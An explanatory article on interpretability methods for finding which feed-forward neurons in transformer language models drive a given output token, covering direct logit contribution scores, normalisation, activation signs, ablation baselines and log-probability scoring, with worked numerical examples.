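# Identifying the feed-forward neurons that drive a language model's output token

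## What a feed-forward neuron is and what must be fixed before scoring it

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention and feed-forward steps through dozens of layers. Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of small units called neurons, and some interpretability researchers try to find out which of them made a model produce a particular word. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) gives counts for two older models. GPT2-large has 36 layers of 5,120 feed-forward neurons, or about 184,000 in total, and Llama-7B has 32 layers of 11,008, or about 352,000.

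Researchers usually score every neuron, select those with the highest scores, and intervene on them to see whether the output changes. For the scores to be meaningful, researchers must first settle several things, starting with what a neuron is.

### From a prompt to a next token

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2 has 50,257 of them), and looks up a vector for each. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream: at any depth it is simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. For one position and layer $l$,

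$$r^{l} = r^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

where $A^l$ is the attention output and $F^l$ the feed-forward output. Attention carries information from one position to another, so that the vector at "is" can come to hold something about France. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

After the last layer $L$ the model normalises the vector at the final position, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. That matrix has one row $u_w$ for each vocabulary token $w$, and the product is one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

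$$z_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(r^{L}), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

Since $r^L$ is a sum, the logit of "Paris" is very nearly a sum too, so we can ask how much of it came from one neuron. It isn't exactly a sum because normalisation divides by a size that depends on the whole vector. The usual solution is to hold that divisor at its value on the given prompt, so that the contributions add up to the logit.

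### The layer's output as a sum over neurons

The plain feed-forward layer, the kind in GPT-2, has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them. Write $x$ for the normalised residual vector that enters the layer. Each neuron $i$ has an input vector $k_i$ (a row of the first matrix) and an output vector $v_i$ (a column of the second), and, leaving out constant bias terms,

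$$F(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

The number $a_i$ is the neuron's activation. On any input, the neuron adds its fixed output vector, scaled by $a_i$, to the residual stream, so only the activation changes from prompt to prompt.

Newer models complicate the activation and leave the sum alone. Shazeer proposed gated layers for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). They have three weight matrices where the plain layer has two, so each neuron gets a second input vector, the gate vector $g_i$. In the most common variant, SwiGLU,

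$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with SwiGLU layers, so SwiGLU is the case that matters for most current work.

A gated neuron can add or subtract its output vector, because its activation can be positive or negative. In a plain layer with the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers by zero), activations are never negative, so a neuron can only add its output vector. For example, if a gated neuron's gate product is 2, Swish gives about 1.76. If the other product is 3, the activation is about 5.3; if it is −3, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron pushes in the opposite direction. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also point out, in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output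 Functionality*, that flipping the signs of both $k_i$ and $v_i$ leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of an output vector is therefore a convention, so telling whether a gated neuron helped "Paris" also requires its activation on this prompt.

### Why the activations count as neurons

In a feed-forward layer, "neurons" could mean either the activations $a_i$ just before the output matrix or the coordinates of $F(x)$, the layer's output after that matrix. Some earlier work that compared "neurons" with other units of analysis used the output coordinates, and this choice matters a great deal.

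The argument for the activations is about rotation. The function $\sigma$ acts on each activation separately, so if somebody mixed the activations together before applying it, the layer would compute something else. The architecture itself singles these coordinates out, and the literature calls such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such feature in theory. As Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate it, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same model. Coordinate 17 of a layer's output is then no more special than any other direction. (Practice is a little messier: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that residual coordinates do have some special status in trained models, and provisionally blamed the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.)

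In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the components behind subject-verb agreement, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked the components by a gradient-based score and counted how many they had to keep for the model to still prefer the correct verb form. They needed about a hundred times fewer activations than output coordinates. They suggest the privileged basis as the reason, which is still a hypothesis, but the gap is large enough to justify using activations. Here, a neuron always means one activation together with the output vector it multiplies.

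### Keys, values and promoted tokens

A neuron's contribution is a fixed output vector times a number. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the most influential account of what this vector is for. It interprets the neuron's input vector as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the output vector as the value that the layer retrieves when the pattern appears.

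They tested the key half on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, collected the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Neurons in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a shared last word, while those in upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows.

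For the value half, they multiplied each output vector by the unembedding matrix, as though it were a final residual vector, and looked at which tokens scored highest. This method is called vocabulary projection, and much of the later work on scoring depends on it. Applied to the residual stream, it shows how a prediction develops across layers. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) projected GPT2-XL's residual stream at each layer for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". They found "Cape" among the ten highest tokens at layer 39 and "South" in first place three layers later.

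Geva and colleagues tested this projection on single neurons by checking whether the top token of each output vector matched the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess, so there is a real signal in the upper layers, though most neurons there still don't match. One explanation they offer for the low rate in early layers is that those layers do not use the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix. If that is right, we learn little about what an early neuron does by projecting its output vector, even when the list of tokens looks meaningful.

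A second paper by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, examines how a neuron affects the prediction on a given input. Adding $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of token $w$ by $e^{a_i (u_w \cdot v_i)}$. This formula omits layer normalisation, but the paper reports that its findings still hold when normalisation is included. The dot product $u_w \cdot v_i$ depends only on the weights, and the activation $a_i$ only on the input. Their product is the direct contribution score, discussed in its own section below.

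Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each output vector in a sample and could assign 55% of these tokens to a recognisable concept in one model and 37% in GPT-2. They also found concepts in random vectors, but less often, at 23% and 16% respectively.

The same paper argues that feed-forward layers work mainly by raising the scores of some tokens and only secondarily by lowering the scores of their rivals. The evidence is better for GPT-2 than for the other model. When a GPT-2 layer moved the eventual output token into first place, the ten largest neuron contributions in that layer gave that token a mean score of 1.3, compared with 0.01 for ten random ones. When a layer moved a token out of first place, the mean for that token was still slightly positive (0.1), which suggests that it was overtaken because other tokens gained more. In the other model, both means were close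 to zero.

Neither paper implies that a single neuron determines the output. In the 2020 experiments, 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's output was not the top token of any neuron in the layer.

### Direct effect, total effect and ablation

Projection measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. The neuron adds its vector to the residual stream, which carries it to the end of the model, where the unembedding matrix turns it into logits. But every later layer also takes the changed residual stream as input and may change its own output in response. The neuron's total effect includes both the direct effect and the effects of these responses.

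A neuron's direct and total effects can differ completely. For example, a neuron might activate at the position of "France" and add a vector meaning roughly "European country". A later attention layer copies this information to the last position, "is", where it causes a later neuron to raise the logit of "Paris". The first neuron's direct effect on the answer is zero, because the model unembeds only the vector at the last position for this prediction, but its total effect might be large.

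A component's total effect can also be smaller than its direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components that compensate when a researcher disables the one that normally does the task. They cite a study in which the backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A component with a direct effect of 1 would then have a total effect of about 0.3.

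Removing only the neuron's own term from the final sum, while keeping every later layer's output fixed, gives the direct effect. Changing the neuron's activation and recomputing everything after it gives the total effect. Changing an activation in this way is called ablation, and three replacement values are common.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, as if the neuron had added nothing.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset, which removes what is particular to this prompt and keeps the neuron's usual level.
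- Resample ablation sets it to the value that the neuron takes on another prompt, say "The capital of Italy is".

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the last of these. They argue that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and that a value from a real prompt tends to leave the model in a more normal state. Their objection to zero seems weaker for the ReLU model above, where half or more of the neurons in a layer are already at zero on a typical input. It is stronger for a neuron that is well away from zero on nearly all text, because setting that neuron to zero removes something that every later layer almost always receives in its input.

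### Choosing the token, position, measure and baseline

Even with all this in place, one could score the same neurons on the same prompt in many ways and get different top-ranked neurons. The ranking depends on four settings, which papers do not always state prominently.

Before scoring neurons, we must choose whether to explain the correct answer or the token the model would actually output. For "The capital of France is", the correct answer is "Paris", but a model may well give its highest probability to "a" or "the", since a sentence could easily continue that way. Yu and Ananiadou target the correct answer and use only prompts where it ranks among the model's ten most likely tokens. Its average probability in their data was 7.1% for GPT2-large and 21.5% for Llama-7B, so on many of those prompts the neurons they found were probably raising the probability of a token that the model would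 not have produced.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used the model's own top token as the target. With ten million prompts and no answer key, they had little alternative. In a study of questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues summed the five highest logits, so a neuron gets credit for raising any of them.

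An answer like "Buenos Aires" may take several tokens. The model produces one token at a time, so researchers usually explain only the first. Finding the neurons that drive "Aires" is a separate task, with "Buenos" added to the prompt.

A neuron has one activation at every position in the text, so one must choose which positions to score. Most researchers look at the last position, here "is", because the model computes its prediction from the vector there. Shilov and colleagues both score and ablate neurons only at that position, so they miss a neuron that activated only at "France". Arora and colleagues include such neurons by treating the same neuron at different positions as separate items.

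Another option is not to distinguish between token positions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages each neuron's activation over all the tokens of a string and sets the selected neurons to zero at every position except the first. This suits the study of a property of a whole passage, such as its narrative. For a single next token, it would not separate the neurons that respond to "France" from those that make "Paris" more likely.

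The same neuron can be important or irrelevant depending only on the formula used as the **output measure**. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the", with logits 2, 1 and 2 before the neuron adds anything. The table gives the change that each of four invented neurons makes.

| What the neuron does | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" minus "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" | Log probability of "Paris" |
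|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "Paris" by 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.24 | +0.45 |
| Raises "Paris" and "Rome" by 1 | +1 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.31 |
| Lowers "Rome" by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Raises all three by 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain logit is the simplest quantity to split into parts, but it gives full credit to a neuron that raises every logit equally, even though that neuron doesn't change the output probabilities. Yu and Ananiadou point out that a token's own logit doesn't determine its probability by itself, since adding 3, 1, 1, 1 to four logits gives the same distribution as adding 6, 4, 4, 4.

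The logit difference removes that problem and narrows the question to why the model outputs "Paris" rather than "Rome". A neuron that supports capital cities in general therefore scores zero, while one that only suppresses "Rome" scores as highly as one that promotes "Paris". Whether that is a fault depends on what you want to know. The logit difference seems well suited to subject-verb agreement, where the choice is between "is" and "are".

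Probability and log probability both take every rival token into account, but they differ most when the token's probability is low. If a neuron raises the logit of a token with probability $p$ by a small amount, the probability rises by about that amount times $p(1-p)$, and the log probability by about that amount times $1-p$. For a token at 1%, the rise in log probability is a hundred times the rise in probability. Scoring by probability therefore gives little credit to neurons that raise a very unlikely answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that probability can also miss components that work against the answer, which makes sense because a probability already near zero can barely fall.

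The choice of measure can even change where a fact seems to be located. When that study replaced feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL with values from a second run, the last token of the subject ("France" in our prompt) appeared more important when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

Probability has the advantage of being easy to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses story prompts on which the target token has a probability of at least 80% before ablation. A score of 0.2 after ablation means that this probability fell to a fifth of its original value. Removing 11 random neurons left it at 0.998 of its original value.

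A neuron's contribution is measured against a baseline. A zero baseline compares the neuron with one that adds nothing, so its whole activation counts, while a contrasting prompt counts only the difference between its activations on the two prompts. Suppose a neuron that responds to questions about capitals has activation 3 on both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", while a neuron for France has activations of 2 and 0. With the zero baseline, the capital neuron may well score higher. With the Italian prompt as the baseline, it contributes nothing, while the France neuron's full activation of 2 still counts. A third neuron that is inactive on the French prompt but active on the Italian one contributes nothing under the zero baseline. It can score under the contrast, because its inactivity on the French prompt is part of why the answer is not "Rome".

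So the contrasting prompt isolates the step from country to city and hides everything the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. The comparison finds the components that distinguish the two people but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country. The method also needs a closely matched second prompt for every prompt, which exists for templates but rarely for ordinary text.

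The zero baseline works anywhere, but it can give high scores to neurons that have little to do with the prompt. Shilov and colleagues, whose score uses this baseline, found 17 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that each ranked among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and they had to set these aside as "always on". Scoring "Paris" against zero will probably put some of these neurons near the top of the list too.

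## Scoring a neuron by its direct contribution to a token's logit

The simplest way to score a neuron is to measure its direct effect on the token's logit, with zero as the baseline. The score is the amount the neuron's vector adds to that logit through the residual stream alone.

### From the residual sum to a score per neuron

The last residual vector is the sum of the original token vector $r^0$ and all the layer outputs. If we write each feed-forward output as a sum over its neurons (again without bias terms), the vector at the last position is

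$$r^{L} = r^{0} + \sum_{l} A^{l} + \sum_{l}\sum_{i} a_i^{l}\, v_i^{l}$$

The unembedding matrix takes the dot product of this vector with $u_w$, the vector for token $w$. A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. If we ignore the final normalisation for the moment,

$$u_w \cdot r^{L} = u_w \cdot r^{0} + \sum_{l} u_w \cdot A^{l} + \sum_{l}\sum_{i} a_i^{l}\,(u_w \cdot v_i^{l})$$

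The double sum has one term per neuron, and that term is the direct contribution score:

$$s_i^{l}(w) = a_i^{l}\,(u_w \cdot v_i^{l})$$

Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. A neuron has the output vector $(0.5, -1, 2)$ and an activation of 2, and the token's unembedding vector is $(1, 0, 0.5)$. The dot product is $0.5 \times 1 + (-1) \times 0 + 2 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, and multiplying by the activation gives a score of 3.0. The second coordinate of the neuron's output vector doesn't affect this token's score, because the unembedding vector is zero there.

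The formula does not include depth, so a neuron in layer 3 gets the same score as one in layer 30 if their activations and output vectors match. This is correct for a direct effect, but a later layer may respond to the early neuron by adding the opposite vector. If the early neuron adds 3 to the logit and the later layer subtracts 3, the early neuron keeps its high score even though the later layer has cancelled its contribution.

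### The matrix form and its cost

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, wrote the score as a matrix operation that covers every neuron in a layer and every token in the vocabulary. Let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix and $W_{out}^l$ the output matrix of layer $l$. In the product $W_U W_{out}^l$, the entry in row $w$ and column $i$ is the dot product $u_w \cdot v_i$. Scaling each column by its neuron's activation gives

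$$Q^{l} = \left(W_U W_{out}^{l}\right) \circ (a^{l})^{\top}$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry, with the same row of activations applied to every token. The entry of $Q^l$ for token $w$ and neuron $i$ is the direct contribution score, and each row adds up to the layer's whole contribution to one token. The entry-by-entry product is essential here. The ordinary product $W_U W_{out}^l a^l$ adds up the neurons straight away and returns one number per token, so it can't show which neuron contributed what.

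The method takes little compute. One forward pass supplies the activations, and the dot products depend only on the weights. For a single target token, we need one row of the product in each layer. In a model the size of Llama-7B, whose residual vectors have 4,096 coordinates, that takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, roughly a fifth of what the model needs to process one token. A full table for its 32,000 vocabulary tokens would hold more than 11 billion numbers, but few questions require it. Pan and colleagues proposed the score as a replacement for gradient-based methods, largely because they considered those methods too slow.

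### What the final normalisation changes

Their derivation multiplies $r^L$ by the unembedding matrix directly, whereas the models they studied normalise $r^L$ first. In Llama-type models the normalisation divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. With $\gamma$ for the vector of gains and $d$ for the number of coordinates, the logit is

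$$z_w = \frac{(\gamma \circ u_w) \cdot r^{L}}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j} (r^{L}_j)^2}$$

The gains are fixed weights, so we can fold them into the unembedding vector and write $\tilde{u}_w = \gamma \circ u_w$. The scale $\rho$ depends on the whole residual vector, so we freeze it at its value on the given prompt, as before. Each neuron's contribution is then

$$\frac{a_i^{l}\,(\tilde{u}_w \cdot v_i^{l})}{\rho}$$

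and these contributions, together with those of the attention layers and the original token vector, add up exactly to the logit. In the worked example, with all gains equal to 1 and a scale of 6, the score of 3.0 becomes 0.5 logits.

GPT-2 uses a slightly different normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned bias. The logit is still a sum of contributions, because we can subtract each output vector's mean separately, and the bias adds the same constant to a token's logit on every prompt.

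Leaving out the gains can change the ranking on a single prompt, but leaving out the scale can't, because the scale multiplies every neuron's score by the same factor. For example, a second neuron with the output vector $(2, 0, 0)$ and the same activation as the first has a dot product of 2 with $(1, 0, 0.5)$, so it ranks above the first neuron, whose dot product is 1.5. If the gain on the third coordinate is 4, the first neuron's dot product rises to 4.5 while the second's stays at 2, so the first neuron ranks higher.

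The scale matters when we compare prompts. A raw score of 3.0 contributes half a logit when the scale is 6 and a quarter of a logit when it is 12. Averaging raw scores over many prompts therefore gives extra weight to prompts with a large final residual vector, and the average isn't in logits.

Freezing the scale hides any effect a neuron has on it. Suppose the final residual vector in our example is $(2, -10, 2)$, which has a root mean square of 6. The token's logit is then $(2 + 1)/6 = 0.5$. Suppose also that another neuron contributed $(0, -8, 0)$ to that vector. Its dot product with the unembedding vector is zero, so its direct contribution is zero. Without this neuron, however, the vector would be $(2, -2, 2)$, the scale would fall to 2, and the logit would be 1.5, which means the neuron lowered the logit by 1.0.

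A neuron like this lowers the model's confidence more than it changes which token has the highest logit, because it shrinks many logits in the same proportion. Trained models contain neurons that work roughly this way, which are covered in a later section. The frozen scale is probably accurate enough for most single neurons, since one neuron among hundreds of thousands rarely changes the length of the final vector much. The assumption is riskier for a large group of neurons or a neuron with an unusually large output.

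The remaining step, from logits to probabilities, is the subject of the next section.

### The sign of a contribution

Both factors in the score can be negative. A neuron raises a token's logit when its activation and dot product have the same sign, and lowers it when their signs differ. The table uses the neuron from the worked example with token A, whose unembedding vector is $(1, 0, 0.5)$, and token B, whose unembedding vector is $(0, 1, 0)$.

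| Token | Dot product | Score at activation 2 | Score at activation −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| B | −1.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

Vocabulary projection uses only the weights, so it ranks A above B on either prompt. On the prompt with activation −2, the neuron demotes A and promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list, so someone who reads its top tokens would wrongly conclude that it promotes A there.

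This matters mainly in gated layers. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, can output negative values, but none below about −0.17. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe the gate vector as controlling whether a gated neuron is active, and the other input vector as determining the sign of its activation, since the gate's output is mostly positive. They generated two verbal descriptions for each neuron they described, one for positive activations and one for negative.

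They also use the skewness of a vector's projection, which measures how lopsided its dot products are across the vocabulary. They call a vector promoting if the skewness is positive, meaning the extreme values are mostly positive, and suppressing if it is negative, meaning the extreme values are mostly negative. For an output vector, these labels apply only when the neuron's activation is positive. When the activation is negative, a "suppressing" neuron promotes the tokens it is labeled as suppressing.

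The sign also affects how to sort the scores. Sorting from highest to lowest puts the neurons that raised the token's logit first and those that lowered it last, so the top ten all raised it. Sorting by absolute value mixes the two groups, which helps find large effects of either kind but is misleading if the aim is to explain why the model output the token.

### Ranking neurons for the nouns in image captions

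Pan and colleagues applied the score to LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models that take images as well as text. LLaVA is built on Llama 2 13B, and InstructBLIP on the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna. In both, an image encoder and an adapter turn a picture into a series of vectors that the language model processes like tokens (256 in LLaVA and 32 in InstructBLIP). The scored neurons are in the language model's feed-forward layers.

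For each picture, they asked the model to describe it in a few words and had it choose the most probable token at every step. A standard language-processing tool then picked out the nouns in the caption. For each noun token, they scored every neuron at the last position before the model produced that token, and ranked the neurons of all layers in one list. The target was therefore always the model's own output, even when the noun did not fit the picture.

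Their equations describe a plain feed-forward layer and define a neuron's activation as the output of the activation function. Both language models have gated layers, where this definition, read literally, would give the Swish value alone. The derivation requires the full product of the two factors, because that product multiplies the output vector. With the Swish value alone, the score would have the wrong size and often the wrong sign.

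They compared the score with two baselines on 1,000 images from SBU, a collection of captioned photographs. One baseline ranked neurons by activation alone, and the other was a gradient-based method that Schwettmann and colleagues had published earlier in 2023. When LLaVA was given a picture of a church, the most active neurons mostly had punctuation marks and word fragments as their top tokens, and the gradient-based method also returned mostly fragments. The neuron with the highest direct contribution, in layer 31, had "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche" as its top tokens. The next two were a layer-34 neuron with words about religion and a layer-39 neuron with "Luther" and "Bishop".

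To measure this over all the images, they took the ten highest-ranked neurons for each noun and compared the noun with those neurons' top tokens. The table gives the average BERTScore, which measures the similarity between words using a language model's internal representations of them.

| Model | Activation alone | Gradient-based score | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
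| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |

Direct contribution also ranks first in both models by two other similarity measures. The ranking of the baselines is less consistent. By BERTScore, activation alone does much worse than the gradient-based score in LLaVA but much better in InstructBLIP.

This comparison favours the direct score by design. The score contains the dot product between the neuron's output vector and the noun's unembedding vector, so a neuron can hardly rank highly unless the noun is prominent in its projection. The gradient-based method scores neurons at the positions of the image patches. A neuron there might respond to a steeple and pass that information to later layers without having "church" or anything similar among its own top tokens. The table is good evidence that the direct score selects neurons with readable projections, but much weaker evidence that those neurons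 mattered more to the caption.

The same reservation applies in part to their other results. They took sets of five images whose captions shared a noun and counted how many of the top 100 neurons all five had in common. The share was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP. For the gradient-based method, it was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP. Some of the overlap is automatic, because a neuron's dot product with "church" is the same for every picture of a church and only its activation varies.

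They also found that the top ten neurons for a noun in LLaVA averaged a score of 2.333 on related concepts and 0.014 on random ones. In InstructBLIP, the averages were 1.774 and 0.008. Selection again explains part of the gap, because they had picked those neurons for their high scores on the noun.

Two further experiments changed the model itself. The first added random noise to the output vectors of the top five neurons for a noun. LLaVA had originally captioned one picture as a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. With noise in the neurons for "sky", the caption still described a tree and its leaves but didn't mention the sky. Noise in the neurons for "tree" or "branches" made the output nonsensical. Noise in five random neurons didn't change the caption.

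The control of five randomly drawn neurons is weaker than it looks, because the noise is multiplied by each neuron's activation before it reaches the residual stream, and random neurons are probably close to inactive on any given picture. The top five must be active to get a high score, so they pass on much more of the noise. Five neurons with equally large activations but low scores would have made a fairer comparison.

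In the second experiment they replaced the noise with a calculated change. They adjusted each of the top five output vectors to lower the original noun's score and raise that of another noun, with a penalty for large changes. If $v_i'$ is the adjusted vector, the quantity to minimise is

$$a_i\,(u_{\text{old}} \cdot v_i' - u_{\text{new}} \cdot v_i') + \beta\,\lVert v_i' - v_i \rVert$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. After a change from "cat" to "monkey", both models captioned a picture of a sleeping white cat as a white monkey sleeping in a tree. A change to "clock" went less well in LLaVA, which repeated the word three times in a garbled caption. They also changed "bird" to "cat" using one photograph and tried the edited model on others. A second photograph of a bird now got a caption about a cat, while the caption of a river stayed the same.

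The river result is more informative than the noise test because it suggests that the edited neurons contribute to captions about birds and have little influence elsewhere. Still, rewriting a neuron to promote "cat" shows only that the model's output is sensitive to that neuron's vector, not that the original vector caused the model to write "bird". FiNE, a later fact-editing method discussed with the intervention tests, uses the same score.

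Pan and colleagues scored each neuron separately, which left open how several neurons act together. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* using fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. They adjusted neuron activations according to these sets and reported better answers to questions about images.

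### Output vectors that mix several concepts

The church neuron is unusually clear. Many output vectors combine several unrelated concepts, so their top tokens make a confusing list. If a vector promotes both church words and chess words, its dot product with "church" is still exactly what it adds to that logit (up to the scale). But the score is harder to interpret, because the neuron raises the chess words at the same time, and a high score for "church" doesn't mean that the neuron is about churches.

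Avrahamy and colleagues propose a way to tell the two kinds of vector apart. They project a vector onto the vocabulary and compute the kurtosis of the resulting numbers, which measures how much of their spread comes from a few extreme values:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all tokens, and subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero. If 999 tokens in every 1,000 follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining one has the value 10, the kurtosis is about 7.7. A vector that acts strongly on a small set of tokens and hardly at all on the rest therefore has high kurtosis.

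They tested the idea on "concept vectors", neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier research had identified as encoding a single concept. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and higher than 95% in OLMo-7B. The test isn't fully independent, since these neurons were already known for the clear patterns in their vocabulary projections. Changes in kurtosis during training are harder to attribute to how the neurons were selected. In OLMo-2-7B, the median kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in the middle and final layers.

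If single-concept vectors have high kurtosis, it may be possible to pull a mixed vector apart by looking for nearby directions with high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, does this using only the weights:

1. Take a neuron's weight vector $w$ and apply a reflection (which, despite the method's name, is not strictly a rotation) to get a new vector $v$ of the same length.
2. Adjust the reflection by gradient descent so that the projection of $v$ onto the vocabulary has high kurtosis, while a penalty keeps $v$ pointing in a similar direction to $w$.
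3. Save $v$ as one "vocabulary channel" and mask the tokens with the most extreme values in its projection.
4. Start again from the original $w$, 50 times in all, so that each run has to find a channel with different tokens.

The quantity that step 2 minimises is

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(z)\right) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

where $z$ is the projection of $v$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of kurtosis against similarity. The masking is necessary, because repeated runs without it kept finding the same channel. They also mask "glitch tokens" from the start. These are tokens that the model rarely saw in training, and the extreme lengths of their vectors can produce high kurtosis without any concept behind it.

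To check the channels of output vectors, they subtracted one channel from a neuron's output vector and inserted the result into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives. The channel's tokens became 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's output. Removing a different channel of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with large variation between cases. So the channels seem fairly separate, at least when the model decodes the vector in isolation. They did not measure whether removing a channel changes the next token on ordinary text, which would matter more for explaining an output.

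The evidence on gate vectors does involve ordinary text. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then examples that matched it and examples that didn't. The matching examples activated the neuron significantly more for 46% to 71% of the channels, depending on the model and layer. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts, reached 33% to 49%, and random descriptions reached 17% to 25%. In Gemma-2-2B, splitting the raw projection's list of top tokens into successive batches and treating each batch as a concept did no better than chance. A longer list of top tokens is therefore unlikely to be enough for a mixed neuron.

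The dot product is linear, so one could in principle split a neuron's direct contribution among its channels. The shares would not be exact, because the channels overlap. The channels can still show whether "church" belongs to one of several groups of tokens that the neuron raises together.

ROTATE takes far more compute than the direct contribution score. Processing one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 6.7 hours on one H100 GPU, so all 32 layers would take around nine days. A sample of 100 neurons from a layer takes less than half an hour, so it is more practical to compute the direct contribution scores first and apply ROTATE only to the highest-scoring neurons.

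## Scoring a neuron by the change in a token's log probability

The direct contribution score counts the full increase in a token's logit even if the neuron raises every other logit by the same amount. Such a neuron leaves the probabilities unchanged because all the exponentials in the softmax grow by the same factor, which cancels. To find the neurons that made a token more likely, we need a score that also accounts for each neuron's effect on the other tokens' logits.

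### A four-token example

Yu and Ananiadou show the problem with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first token starts with a probability of 0.032 and the last with 0.644. The table shows what happens to the first token when various invented neurons add to the four logits.

| Added to the four logits | Direct score | Direct score minus mean | New probability | Change in log probability |
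|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.197 | +1.81 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.197 | +1.81 |
| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.644 | +3.00 |
| −6, −2, −2, −2 | −6 | −3 | 0.0006 | −3.97 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.006 | −1.63 |

The neuron that adds 6, 4, 4, 4 adds 3 more to every token's logit than the neuron that adds 3, 1, 1, 1. Because the difference is the same for every token, both neurons produce the same distribution and raise the first token's log probability from −3.44 to −1.63, even though the first neuron's direct score is twice the second's.

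We can correct for this by subtracting each neuron's average contribution over the whole vocabulary. Both neurons then score 1.5. In a real model this takes almost no extra compute, because we can subtract the average unembedding vector from $u_w$ once and use the result for every neuron.

The plain average counts all tokens equally, even though the change in log probability depends on which rivals a neuron raises. Suppose one neuron adds 3, 3, 1, 1 and another adds 3, 1, 1, 3. Both score 1 after we subtract the mean. But the first raises an unlikely rival and increases the token's log probability by 1.43, while the second raises the most likely rival and increases it by only 0.33.

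The exact change follows from the softmax formula. Let $x$ be the vector before the neuron's addition, $p_w(x)$ the probability of token $w$ when we decode that vector, and $s_w$ the neuron's direct contribution to $w$. Then

$$\log p_w(x + a_i v_i) - \log p_w(x) = s_w - \log \sum_{w'} p_{w'}(x)\, e^{s_{w'}}$$

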